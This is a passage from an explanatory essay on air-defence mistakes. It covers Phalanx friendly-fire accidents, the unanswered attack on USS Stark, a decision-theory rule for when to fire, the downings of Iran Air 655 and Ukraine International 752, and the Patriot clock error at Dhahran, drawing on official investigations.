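| Missile comes within the gun's effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s | under 2 s |

The gun starts firing well outside its effective range. This makes sense because the missile is flying towards the rounds and the computer needs the first ones to correct its aim. The tracking radar follows both the missile and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and motors turn the gun to close it, a process called closed-loop spotting. Stoner writes that the third round is usually on target, which sounds optimistic for a missile that manoeuvres. Later versions fire 75 rounds a second, so a full magazine of 1,550 lasts about 20 seconds.

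The rounds are dense metal penetrators with no explosive. They stop a missile by setting off its warhead, or by damaging its body so badly that the airflow breaks it up. The computer treats a target as destroyed when it vanishes from the radar, or when its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then moves on to the next target, and the computer can handle up to six at a time.

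Closed-loop spotting corrects the gun's aim but not its choice of target, so it would help no more against a false contact than the radar corrections did off Kiska.

### Three tests and no friend-or-foe query

Stoner lists three tests that a contact must pass before the gun will engage it. It must be approaching the ship. Its course and speed must allow it to hit the ship, either directly or after a turn, so an aircraft passing nearby can pass this test. Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust.

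The Phalanx has no IFF, so it cannot tell friend from foe. A friendly jet that flies low towards the ship at a missile's speed passes all three tests. The tests also do not cover what lies beyond the target. Mechanical stops and software prevent the gun from firing into its own ship's structure, but they do not protect a neighbouring ship.

The Phalanx cannot reach an airliner at cruising height, though the same ship's missiles could. Its rounds travel at most 5.5 km, and an airliner usually flies at about 10 km. The gun can endanger aircraft that fly low and close to the ship, such as helicopters, returning jets and planes towing targets for gunnery practice.

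The mount needs little from the ship beyond electricity, cooling water and a compass heading. The early versions had no connection to the ship's other defences, so they could not receive false tracks over a data link or use what the crew knew about friendly flights. Stale data are a minor risk because the gun's own radars keep measuring the target throughout the engagement. The main danger is misidentification. Version 1B, which first went to sea in 1999, added a thermal camera that lets an operator look at the target. None of the guns in the accidents below had this camera.

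### Hits on friendly ships and aircraft

On 13 October 1989, the American cargo ship El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone off the east coast of the United States. The gun hit the drone, then mistook the falling wreck for a continuing threat and fired at it again. Rounds struck the bridge of another American ship, the Iwo Jima, killing an officer and injuring a petty officer. The mistake caused harm because people had allowed the Iwo Jima to be in the line of fire and within range.

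On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq launched a Silkworm anti-ship missile while the battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions. Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of reflecting strips that lures radar-guided missiles away. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the frigate Jarrett was two to three nautical miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a short burst at the chaff. Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship. Three bounced off, and the fourth went through a thin bulkhead and an empty guest berth without hurting anyone. Missouri was near the limit of the gun's range, so the rounds had lost most of their energy.

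The crew had chosen the mode, but the machine selected the target and fired. The Department of Defense calls the burst a malfunction and gives no cause. A chaff cloud drifts at about the speed of the wind, so it should have failed the speed test unless the radar measured it wrongly or someone had set the minimum very low. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that Missouri's own four Phalanxes were also in automatic mode and did not fire. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* recounts that the decoys confused the Silkworm's guidance and it passed close behind Missouri before the British destroyer Gloucester shot it down with a missile.

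The worst accident happened off Taiwan on 17 September 1994, during a rehearsal for a public exercise. A civilian Learjet was towing a target for the frigate Cheng Kung. The jet was supposed to pass over the ship before the gun fired at the target behind it. The Phalanx fired 3.9 seconds too early, when the jet was about 500 m short of the ship, and killed all four people aboard the jet.

A Learjet flying towards the ship at 250 knots met the gun's criteria, so the gun probably worked as designed. Investigators from Taiwan's defence ministry blamed a series of human errors. The captain had ordered automatic engagement because he feared his crew would otherwise fire too late. He had posted no lookout to watch the jet, which the investigators considered the most serious mistake. The weapons officer had told the crew to report only the target's track, so he could not be sure whether the gun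 had locked on to the target or the jet. When the ship's controller radioed "Prepare on top", the pilot answered "OK, ready", and the weapons officer took this as permission to engage. The crew had not set up the remote panel from which the captain could have stopped the gun.

The towing company had also shortened the cable from the usual 13,000 feet or more to 10,000 because of nearby mountains. At 250 knots, this cut the interval between the jet and the target from at least 31 seconds to 24. The Control Yuan, Taiwan's government watchdog, censured the military in 1995 and said that a consultant from the manufacturer had increased the radar's detection range that day at the navy's request. It also said that the crew resorted to manual control, which is hard to reconcile with the captain's order for automatic engagement. Perhaps the weapons officer activated the gun by hand and the gun then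 selected the jet as its target.

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a target in the Pacific. Both crew members ejected and survived. The radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. According to Stoner, a review board found that the Phalanx was in manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the A-6 had left the gun's engagement zone. The officer therefore gave the order without making sure that the gun was aimed at the right target. Stoner had seen a similar error in 1967 aboard the destroyer Halsey Powell, when a much older gun director locked on to a tow cable and followed it towards the aircraft. The first sign of trouble was a shell that burst halfway along the cable and cut it.

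The Taiwanese and Japanese accidents look similar, although one captain had ordered automatic fire and the other ship's gun was in manual. In manual, a person had to give the order to fire, but this didn't prevent the accident because that person trusted the radar's lock. Keeping the gun switched off until the towing aircraft had passed would have prevented both accidents.

### USS Stark and the gun that did not fire

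On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The United States was not a party to the war, and the attack seems to have been a mistake. In his formal investigation, Rear Admiral Grant Sharp found that the ship fired no weapon and that its Phalanx was in standby throughout (U.S. Navy, 2018, redacted copy).

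The crew had known about the aircraft for about an hour. At 20:50 the Phalanx operator left the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, to go to the toilet. The officer in charge there, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, did not know the operator had gone. At 21:03, when the Mirage was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard warning, and Moncrief answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the aircraft turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed. The aircraft fired its first missile at 21:07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and at first took it for a vessel. The crew radioed their first warning to the aircraft at about 21:08, and the first missile struck at 21:09.

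A working Phalanx in automatic mode might have stopped the missiles, but this is far from certain. According to an analysis from the U.S. Naval Institute, they arrived from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's field of fire. A gun at the stern that can turn 150 degrees to either side cannot cover the 30 degrees on each side of the bow, and the ship never turned to give the gun a clear shot. Sharp also found that a badly connected wire had made the gun intermittently fail one of its tests, and that the crew had not fired it since 22 March.

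The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had kept the gun in manual so that it would not fire on friendly aircraft or ships in the crowded gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. An industry source disputed this, telling the paper that a crew could program the gun to react only to objects as fast as a rocket. The source had a point, but a fast jet can fly at about the same speed as an Exocet, so the captain's fear had some basis, though it doesn't explain why the operator's seat was empty.

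Brindel later blamed the ship's radars and electronics, writing in a letter described in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar* that they had not worked as advertised. Sharp had concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that Brindel and Moncrief left the navy without courts-martial.

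False alarms may also have played a part. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, the operator of the ship's radar-warning receiver had switched off its audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals. The crew may have missed a warning as a result, although it is uncertain whether the receiver detected the Exocets at all.

### A missile within a mile in the Red Sea

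On 30 January 2024, the Houthi movement in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea that came within a mile of the American destroyer Gravely. The ship's Phalanx shot it down. GunMag Warehouse's *The U.S. Navy’s Last Line of Defense*, a retailer's article that quotes the official statement, describes the missile as seconds from impact. At 300 metres per second, it would have reached the ship in about six seconds.

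The Houthis have fired many missiles and drones at ships since late 2023, and warships have mostly shot them down at longer range. The Gravely engagement is a single success, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the gun is, but it shows that a missile can get past all the other defences. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), written for the American navy, describes such weapons as made to respond faster than a person can.

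### When the odds justify firing

Jarrett's gun fired when it should not have, and Stark's did not fire when it should have. A simple rule from decision theory weighs these two errors. Let p be the probability that a contact is attacking, L_wrong the loss from shooting down a harmless aircraft, and L_miss the loss from failing to stop an attack. Firing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_wrong, because it does harm only if the contact is harmless. Holding fire has an expected loss of p × L_miss. Firing is the better choice when

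p > L_wrong / (L_wrong + L_miss)

Suppose that 200 lives, roughly the crew of a frigate, are at risk aboard the ship, and that every life counts equally. If the aircraft carries 4 people, the threshold is 4/204, or about 2%. If it carries 290, like a large airliner, the threshold is 290/490, or about 59%.

These figures assume that an attack would kill everyone aboard and that the weapon never misses. The two Exocets killed 37 of Stark's crew. If the weapon stops an attack only with probability k, the threshold becomes L_wrong / (L_wrong + k × L_miss), because firing then saves fewer lives. Both changes raise it:

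| People in the aircraft | 200 lives at risk, weapon always works | 200 lives at risk, weapon works half the time | 37 lives at risk, weapon always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
| 290 | 59% | 74% | 89% |

The crew of an automatic gun makes this choice in advance, when they select the mode. Here p is the share of objects passing the gun's tests that are actually attacking. In the Red Sea in January 2024, that share may have been high. Off Taiwan in 1994 there was no enemy, so p was zero and no threshold could have justified automatic fire with the Learjet in range.

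### What the rule leaves out

To apply the rule, an officer must estimate p, and the estimate is rarely good. It may be badly wrong, as it was off Kiska, and nobody under pressure can tell 1% from 3%. Uncertainty about p is not in itself a problem, since someone who thinks that 1% and 5% are equally likely should act as if p were 3%. A low threshold also permits many mistakes. A ship that fired every time p was exactly 2% would shoot down 49 harmless aircraft for each attacker. If each harmless aircraft carried four people, 196 people would die to prevent 200 deaths, which is roughly even under the rule.

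The law of armed conflict instead requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and forbids them to attack civilians deliberately. Under the formula, a 2% suspicion about a civilian plane with four people aboard would justify firing, but a court would be very unlikely to accept that. Stark's rules of engagement allowed the ship to use force in self-defence before it was hit, but only if the force was necessary and proportionate.

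The risk of escalation also matters. According to the Naval Institute's analysis, Iraq flew 330 missions of this type in the nine months before the attack, and none struck an American warship. That suggests a starting probability of perhaps 0.3% that a single flight would attack. With one pilot in the Mirage and 200 lives at risk, the threshold for firing is 0.5%, so evidence that doubled the odds would have justified it. Radar locked onto the ship twice that night, and a single lock could easily have doubled the odds. But Iraq was practically an ally, and its aircraft flew over American ships every day. A navy that followed the formula might soon have shot down a friendly state's aircraft. In principle L_wrong can include the political consequences, but nobody has a sound way to convert them into lives.

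The rule also offers only two choices, although a crew often has time to learn more. Suppose p is 10% and the aircraft carries four people. Firing at once has an expected loss of 90% × 4, or 3.6 lives. If the crew waits 30 seconds and identifies the aircraft with certainty, it avoids that loss. Suppose the delay also raises a real attack's chance of success by 5 percentage points. The expected loss from waiting is then 10% × 5% × 200, or one life. Waiting is better even though p is five times the threshold, and it stays better until the delay adds about 18 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success.

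Three days before the attack on Stark, the crew of the destroyer Coontz used such an interval well. When an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles, they asked it to identify itself, turned the ship so that its weapons had a clear line of fire, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards the ship, and the crew could undo all these steps.

An automatic gun can make it safer for a captain to wait before firing. In 1988 the captain of the destroyer Chandler, which was escorting a convoy, held his fire as a Silkworm missile approached. He told reporters he had been within about a minute of launching an anti-aircraft missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe Urged in Missile Firing Near U.S. Warship*. His Phalanx was set to fire automatically if the Silkworm came close, so he could delay his own decision without leaving the ship undefended. This arrangement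 depends on keeping friendly aircraft and ships out of the gun's range, because in automatic mode it would also fire on any that met its criteria for a target.

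## Two airliners shot down as attackers: Iran Air 655 and Ukraine International 752

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian launcher near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just taken off for Kyiv, and killed 176 people. In both cases a person, not an automatic system, decided to fire after mistaking the airliner for an attacker.

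### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) reconstructed the downing of Iran Air 655 in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, using data tapes from the USS Vincennes, radio recordings and the crew's testimony. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, and the tapes recorded what its radar measured and which buttons most of the operators pressed.

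Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. Gunboats of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had fired on its helicopter at about 09:45 local time. Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 10:13, and Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the engagement. At 10:20 a shell jammed in the forward gun. An officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots to aim the rear gun at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre. The captain, Will Rogers, focused mostly on the boats.

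He and his crew also had reasons to expect a hostile aircraft. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas in late June, and its fighters had taken off during a battle with American ships in April. Intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend, and the crew remembered the attack on Stark. But about six airliners were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, compared with roughly one F-14 patrol a day, so on base rates alone an aircraft leaving there was more likely to be an airliner.

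| Local time | Flight 655 in the ship's recorded data | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 ft | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as orders required for every aircraft leaving Iran |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | First radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, about 6,200 ft | The supervisor reports a military code, and the label becomes "F-14" |
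| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | Rogers holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, 11,000 ft | Late in this minute, reports of falling altitude begin |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

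Flight 655 was 27 minutes late, so it did not match the schedule. Rogers decided to shoot about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. When someone suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, he raised his hand in acknowledgment.

Several people had to act correctly before the ship's Aegis system could launch a missile, so the system did not rush the decision to fire. The missile supervisor pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times. The requests failed because the anti-air warfare coordinator, the officer beside him in the chain, kept pressing the wrong buttons and had not completed the authorisation.

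The crew's errors about the aircraft persisted after the shootdown. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. The tapes showed it climbing inside the corridor at about 380 knots. The corridor was 20 miles wide and the airliner was a little over three miles from the centre, but the ship's large display showed the route as a single line. Rogers treated the airliner's distance from that line as suspicious because the airliners he had watched before flew along the centre.

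### A military code from the airfield

The F-14 label came from a single transponder reading. Transponders answer queries in different modes. Only military aircraft use Mode II, while both airliners and military aircraft use Mode III. Flight 655 replied in Mode III with the code 6760 throughout, and the Aegis computer recorded no other reply from it.

The identification supervisor, however, had a separate display for replies from an area he selected by placing a small window over it. He placed the window on the airliner as it took off and left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds, while the airliner's symbol moved six or seven miles towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered the query in Mode II with code 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

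By the horizon formula given earlier, a ship's antenna 20 m above the sea can reach a parked aircraft only within about 30 km, and the airfield was 87 km away. But that morning the air was bending radio waves over the horizon, as it may have done off Kiska. The reply was probably genuine, and the supervisor assigned it to the wrong aircraft because his window was out of date.

In his endorsement of the investigation, Crowe denied that this error was critical. He argued that without it the aircraft would still have been "assumed enemy", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. This underrates the effect of the "F-14" label. Anything leaving Iran was "assumed enemy" by default, but "F-14" looked like a finding, and the headquarters that agreed to the shot relied on it.

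### Nine warnings and no answer

American ships broadcast five warnings on the military distress frequency and four on the civil one. ICAO (1989), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, noted that the airliner could not receive the military frequency. The pilots either were not listening to the civil one or did not realise that the warnings were for them. Fogarty thought the captain was probably too busy with the climb and with two sets of air traffic controllers to monitor the civil frequency. ICAO found that the crew were properly qualified and that nothing suggested they were unfit to fly.

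Even if the crew heard the warnings, they could easily have failed to realize that their plane was the one being addressed. Vincennes called an "unknown aircraft" and identified it by course, speed and position. The speed was ground speed measured by radar, but pilots mainly watch airspeed, which can differ by tens of knots. Only the final civil warning, from the nearby frigate Sides, included a transponder code, and Rogers turned the firing key within about a minute of it.

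The ships could not easily call the controllers, because each had only one radio for the civil band. The crew kept it on the distress frequency, and retuning it could take an hour. Challenging airliners directly could be dangerous too. On 8 June a British Airways flight turned as the frigate Halyburton ordered and nearly collided with another civil aircraft.

Silence on the radio, like a missing IFF reply, was weak evidence of hostility. Crews arriving in the gulf were briefed that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency. Rogers still listed the silence among his reasons for firing.

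### A climb reported as a dive

Flight 655 never descended before the missile hit it. Yet a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, reported over the internal circuit that it was descending, and he made new reports whenever the circuit was free. Three other crew members supported him, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached this conclusion independently.

The correct altitude was on the small readout at each operator's console. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to call up its track on a console, read the altitude and compare it with an earlier one.

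Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have swapped distance and altitude, or passed on distances that others heard as altitudes. This is plausible because the aircraft's altitude was between 10,000 and 15,000 feet while it was between 15 and 10 miles from the ship. General George Crist, the head of United States Central Command, wrote that the reports described the aircraft as descending at 1,000 feet per mile. A listener would get the same rate by mistaking a countdown of miles, "twelve, eleven, ten", for thousands of feet. The petty officer remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but its recorded altitude there was 12,950 feet.

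Others remembered 7,800 feet, which also appeared in the ship's report to headquarters. The tapes show this altitude about 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Some of the crew evidently saw the number after the shot and later remembered seeing it before.

### The track number that changed hands

A different explanation starts with the airliner's track number, the label crews used for it. The ships shared tracks over Link 11, an older data link which used four-digit track numbers with digits from 0 to 7. That allowed at most 4,096 numbers, so the ships had to reuse them.

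Vincennes first reported the airliner under track number 4474, and Sides reported it as 4131. The computer on Vincennes correctly treated the two tracks as one aircraft, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. At 10:21 the British destroyer Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the south-east.

From then on, anyone on Vincennes who asked for 4474 would have received accurate, current data about the wrong aircraft. Only the position would have looked odd. According to some later accounts, the airliner was reported as "descending" because an officer asked about the old number and heard about a naval aircraft that was losing height. *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters* (Fisher and Kingma, 2001) treats the reuse of the number as one of several data quality failures aboard the ship.

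The tapes give this theory some support. At 10:22 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. The crew later reported 445 knots for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. The altitude fits less well, because 4474 was then between 11,000 and 12,000 feet, not at 7,800. The timing is also a problem, because the system dropped 4474 forty seconds after that look, while the altitude reports reaching Rogers were correct until 10:23:45. Operators could no longer call up 4474 by the time the reports went wrong.

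Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link, because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131. Someone may still have used the old number from memory. The reuse of that number may well explain the crew's belief about the aircraft's speed, but the swapped distances better explain the supposed dive.

### Scenario fulfilment

These slips don't explain why so many people accepted the false reports. Fogarty called in a navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's recollections differed so much from the tapes. They proposed "scenario fulfilment", people's unconscious tendency to make new information fit an event they already expect. Once the petty officer was sure that an F-14 was attacking, only a descent made sense to him, so he could misread or discard the altitude without noticing.

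The idea explains why the mistakes about the aircraft's identity, speed and altitude all made it look more dangerous, when random misreadings should sometimes have made it look more harmless. But it is hard to test, because the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and had to infer what the crew had perceived from the crew's memories. It is compatible with the simpler explanations, since a person can confuse distance with altitude by accident and then miss the mistake because the result is what they expected.

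The way the crew was organised made such a mistake harder to catch. Rogers had moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him, and a less experienced officer took over as coordinator. The petty officer thought the new coordinator was weak and began to lead in his place. The trusted officer told the investigators that he "had no reason to doubt" the reports, and he passed them on without looking at his own console. Crist wrote that a quick glance at it would have shown the altitude increasing.

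On Sides, two operators read the civil code and concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, though their tactical officer did not remember hearing this. The captain judged the aircraft no threat. The comparison is rough, because the crew of Sides had an easier task. The ship was about 18 miles away, was not fighting the boats and did not have an aircraft flying straight at it.

Crowe and Crist differed on how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision to fire. Vincennes had announced its intention to fire before anyone told Rogers of a descent, and only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and his decision. Crist thought the last report might have been pivotal. Some evidence supports his view, since Rogers had let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing and was still undecided. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might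 not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone.

### A launcher with the wrong north

The air-defence operators in Tehran had less time, and their equipment gave them false information. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq housing American troops in retaliation for the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and the operators were expecting a counterattack. Iran denied shooting down Flight 752 for three days, then admitted it.

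Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board published its final report in March 2021. It blamed a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries a radar and short-range missiles. The vehicle had moved about 100 metres, and its crew had not properly reset its north reference afterwards. Every bearing on its display was therefore wrong by about 105 degrees. The Board gave this sequence:

| Local time | Event |
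|---|---|
| 06:12 | Flight 752 takes off, almost an hour late |
| 06:13:56 | The launcher's operator detects a target at a bearing of 250 degrees, on a course of 52 degrees |
| 06:14:19 | He reports it over the network, but the message does not reach the coordination centre |
| 06:14:39 | With no answer, he fires without the permission that his orders required |
| About 30 seconds later | He fires a second missile |

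The airliner's true bearing from the launcher was 143 degrees and its true course was 309. It had taken off south-east of the launcher and was flying north-west, as a departure from Tehran's main airport might. The display showed it coming from the west-south-west and flying north-east. The displayed bearing was off by 107 degrees and the course by 103, which is consistent with a single rotation of about 105 degrees if the measurements were slightly rough.

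A wrong north reference moves an object on the map by

displacement = 2 × r × sin(θ/2)

where r is the object's distance and θ the error in direction. At 10 km, an error of one degree moves it by about 175 m, and an error of 105 degrees by almost 16 km. The missile could still hit, because the radar and the missile guidance shared the same rotated frame. The mistake affected only comparisons with the outside world, such as an airport's position on a map or a report to another unit. If the operator's message had got through, the centre would have looked for an aircraft where there was none.

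The operator launched a missile 43 seconds after the aircraft was detected and 20 seconds after he tried to report it. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, had earlier said that the operator had ten seconds to decide and mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers about 11 km in 43 seconds, nearly the full range of a Tor. If one had been coming, waiting another half-minute might have left him unable to stop it.

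The rotated display explains only part of his mistake. Rotation does not change an object's distance, height or speed. When the airliner's transponder stopped transmitting, the aircraft was flying at about 140 metres per second, about 1,400 metres above the airport, and had been climbing steadily. A cruise missile usually flies much faster and close to the ground. The operator could also have discovered the rotation beforehand by comparing the tracks of other departing airliners with the known direction of the runway.

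### The Iranian and Canadian accounts

The Iranian Board described a chain of separate failures: the misalignment, the lost message, the misidentification and the unauthorised launch. Preventing any one of them, it reasoned, would have saved the aircraft. The military had judged the risk to civil flights low enough to keep the airspace open, provided it approved each departure. It had approved Flight 752, so some people in the defence network knew about the airliner, but the launcher's crew apparently did not.

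Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents on Flight 752 and set up its own forensic team, which reported in June 2021. The team had no access to the launcher, its crew or the wreckage and worked from intelligence, open sources and Iran's publications. It found no evidence that anyone had planned to destroy the airliner, and it agreed that the operator had probably acted on his own after mistaking the plane for a threat.

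The two accounts disagree mainly about how far responsibility extends. The Canadian team considered the misalignment plausible but complained that Iran had offered little evidence for it and little explanation of why so many safeguards had failed at once. The team blamed senior officials for leaving the airspace open, giving airlines no warning and running a poorly controlled air defence. Its criticism is persuasive on the airspace, where the facts are public. Iran remains the only source for the launcher's 105-degree error, although the bearings and courses it published are consistent with each other.

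The Vincennes had measured the airliner's altitude correctly, so a better display or a second person reading the console could have exposed the error. A second person at the Tor's console would have read the same wrong bearing, so that crew needed a check from outside the vehicle, such as a known landmark or a working link to the centre that had approved the flight.

### Display changes and closed airspace

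Fogarty asked the navy to study showing altitude on the large screens and to make the identification window follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe added that the screens should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also wanted crews to train with drones flying like airliners, and he wanted civil flights to climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the gulf. He proposed nothing about reused track numbers because he had ruled them out as a cause.

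Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators and said that nobody would face discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The navy then paid for a long research programme on decisions under stress, known as TADMUS. Its experimental displays showed a track's recent history and set out the evidence for and against a threat, directly addressing scenario fulfilment. Link 16, the successor to Link 11, has more than 500,000 track numbers, so crews need to reuse them far less often. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting responsibility, according to Fandom's *Iran Air Flight 655*.

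Closing the airspace would have saved both aircraft, whatever the crews that fired believed. In 1988 the control tower at Bandar Abbas let Flight 655 leave without warning it about the battle, and Crowe mainly blamed Iran, both for this and for starting the fight. In 2020 Iran controlled both the airport and the missiles. The American aviation regulator had barred American airlines from Iranian airspace a few hours before Flight 752 took off, but the ban did not apply to Ukrainian airlines.

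After the second disaster, Canada started the Safer Skies Initiative to encourage states to share warnings and close dangerous airspace sooner, and ICAO revised its guidance on flying near conflict zones. Each state still decides whether to close its own airspace, and doing so may lose it revenue or alert an enemy to an attack it is planning. In December 2024, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet as it tried to land at Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, and 38 people died.

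## The Patriot battery in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot is an American anti-aircraft missile system that the Army later adapted to shoot down ballistic missiles. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile because of a timing error. The Tor near Tehran made a similar mistake when it got an airliner's position wrong because of a wrong north reference. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, and a third friendly aircraft attacked a Patriot whose radar had locked onto it.

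### A third of a second at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that 97 people were wounded. Six Patriot batteries protected the airfields and ports in the area. Alpha Battery, which covered the air base, had been running for more than 100 hours and never engaged the Scud.

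The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, explained the cause in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). A Patriot radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that flies like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should be next. The computer then processes only echoes from a limited area around that point, called the "range gate". An echo inside the gate confirms that the object is a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer ignores a real Scud outside it.

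The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds. In binary, one tenth has endless digits, just as one third does in decimal. The computer could hold only 24 bits of a number while calculating, so it cut the rest off. The auditors' figures match a value cut off after 23 binary places, which is too small by

0.1 − 838,860 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.00000009537

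The larger number is 2²³. The clock ticks 3.6 million times in 100 hours, so the total error was 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537, or about 0.3433 seconds. The General Accounting Office calculated how far this would shift the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Time error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
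| 72 | 0.2472 s | 494 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The last column assumes a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed given elsewhere in the same report, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 m. The difference hardly matters, because the Patriot lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its width, or about 137 m.

A slow clock would not normally have this effect, because the prediction depends on the time between two echoes. If the computer converts both times in the same way, almost all of the error cancels. For echoes one second apart, only about a millionth of a second remains. The mathematician Robert Skeel offered an explanation in 1992. An earlier software change had introduced a more accurate conversion, but the programmers had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate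 time from a more accurate one, which left an error of the full third of a second.

### A fix that took ten days to arrive

The Patriot's designers expected crews to run it for only a few hours in one place and then move it so that Soviet forces would not find it. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in place for long periods. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had declined to do this because they feared the recorders would shut the system down.

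On 11 February the Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The error grows in proportion to time, so a simple extrapolation gives 50% after 20 hours. According to the General Accounting Office, Army officials did not do this calculation. They thought other users were not running their batteries for eight hours at a time. They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

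On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

A more specific warning could have reached the crew much sooner than the corrected software. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the gate close enough to the target. The people who knew about the fault had not told the crew how to avoid it, and the computer lost track of the Scud.

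The clock error explains why Alpha Battery did not fire, but it is much less certain that firing would have stopped the Scud and saved the soldiers. As Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) recounts, the Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds in the war, then reduced its estimate to 79% over Saudi Arabia and 40% over Israel. A later General Accounting Office report put the figure at 9%, and the Israeli military put it at 2%. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long dispute between the Army and its critics.

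### A Tornado returning to Kuwait

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had orders to defend against ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

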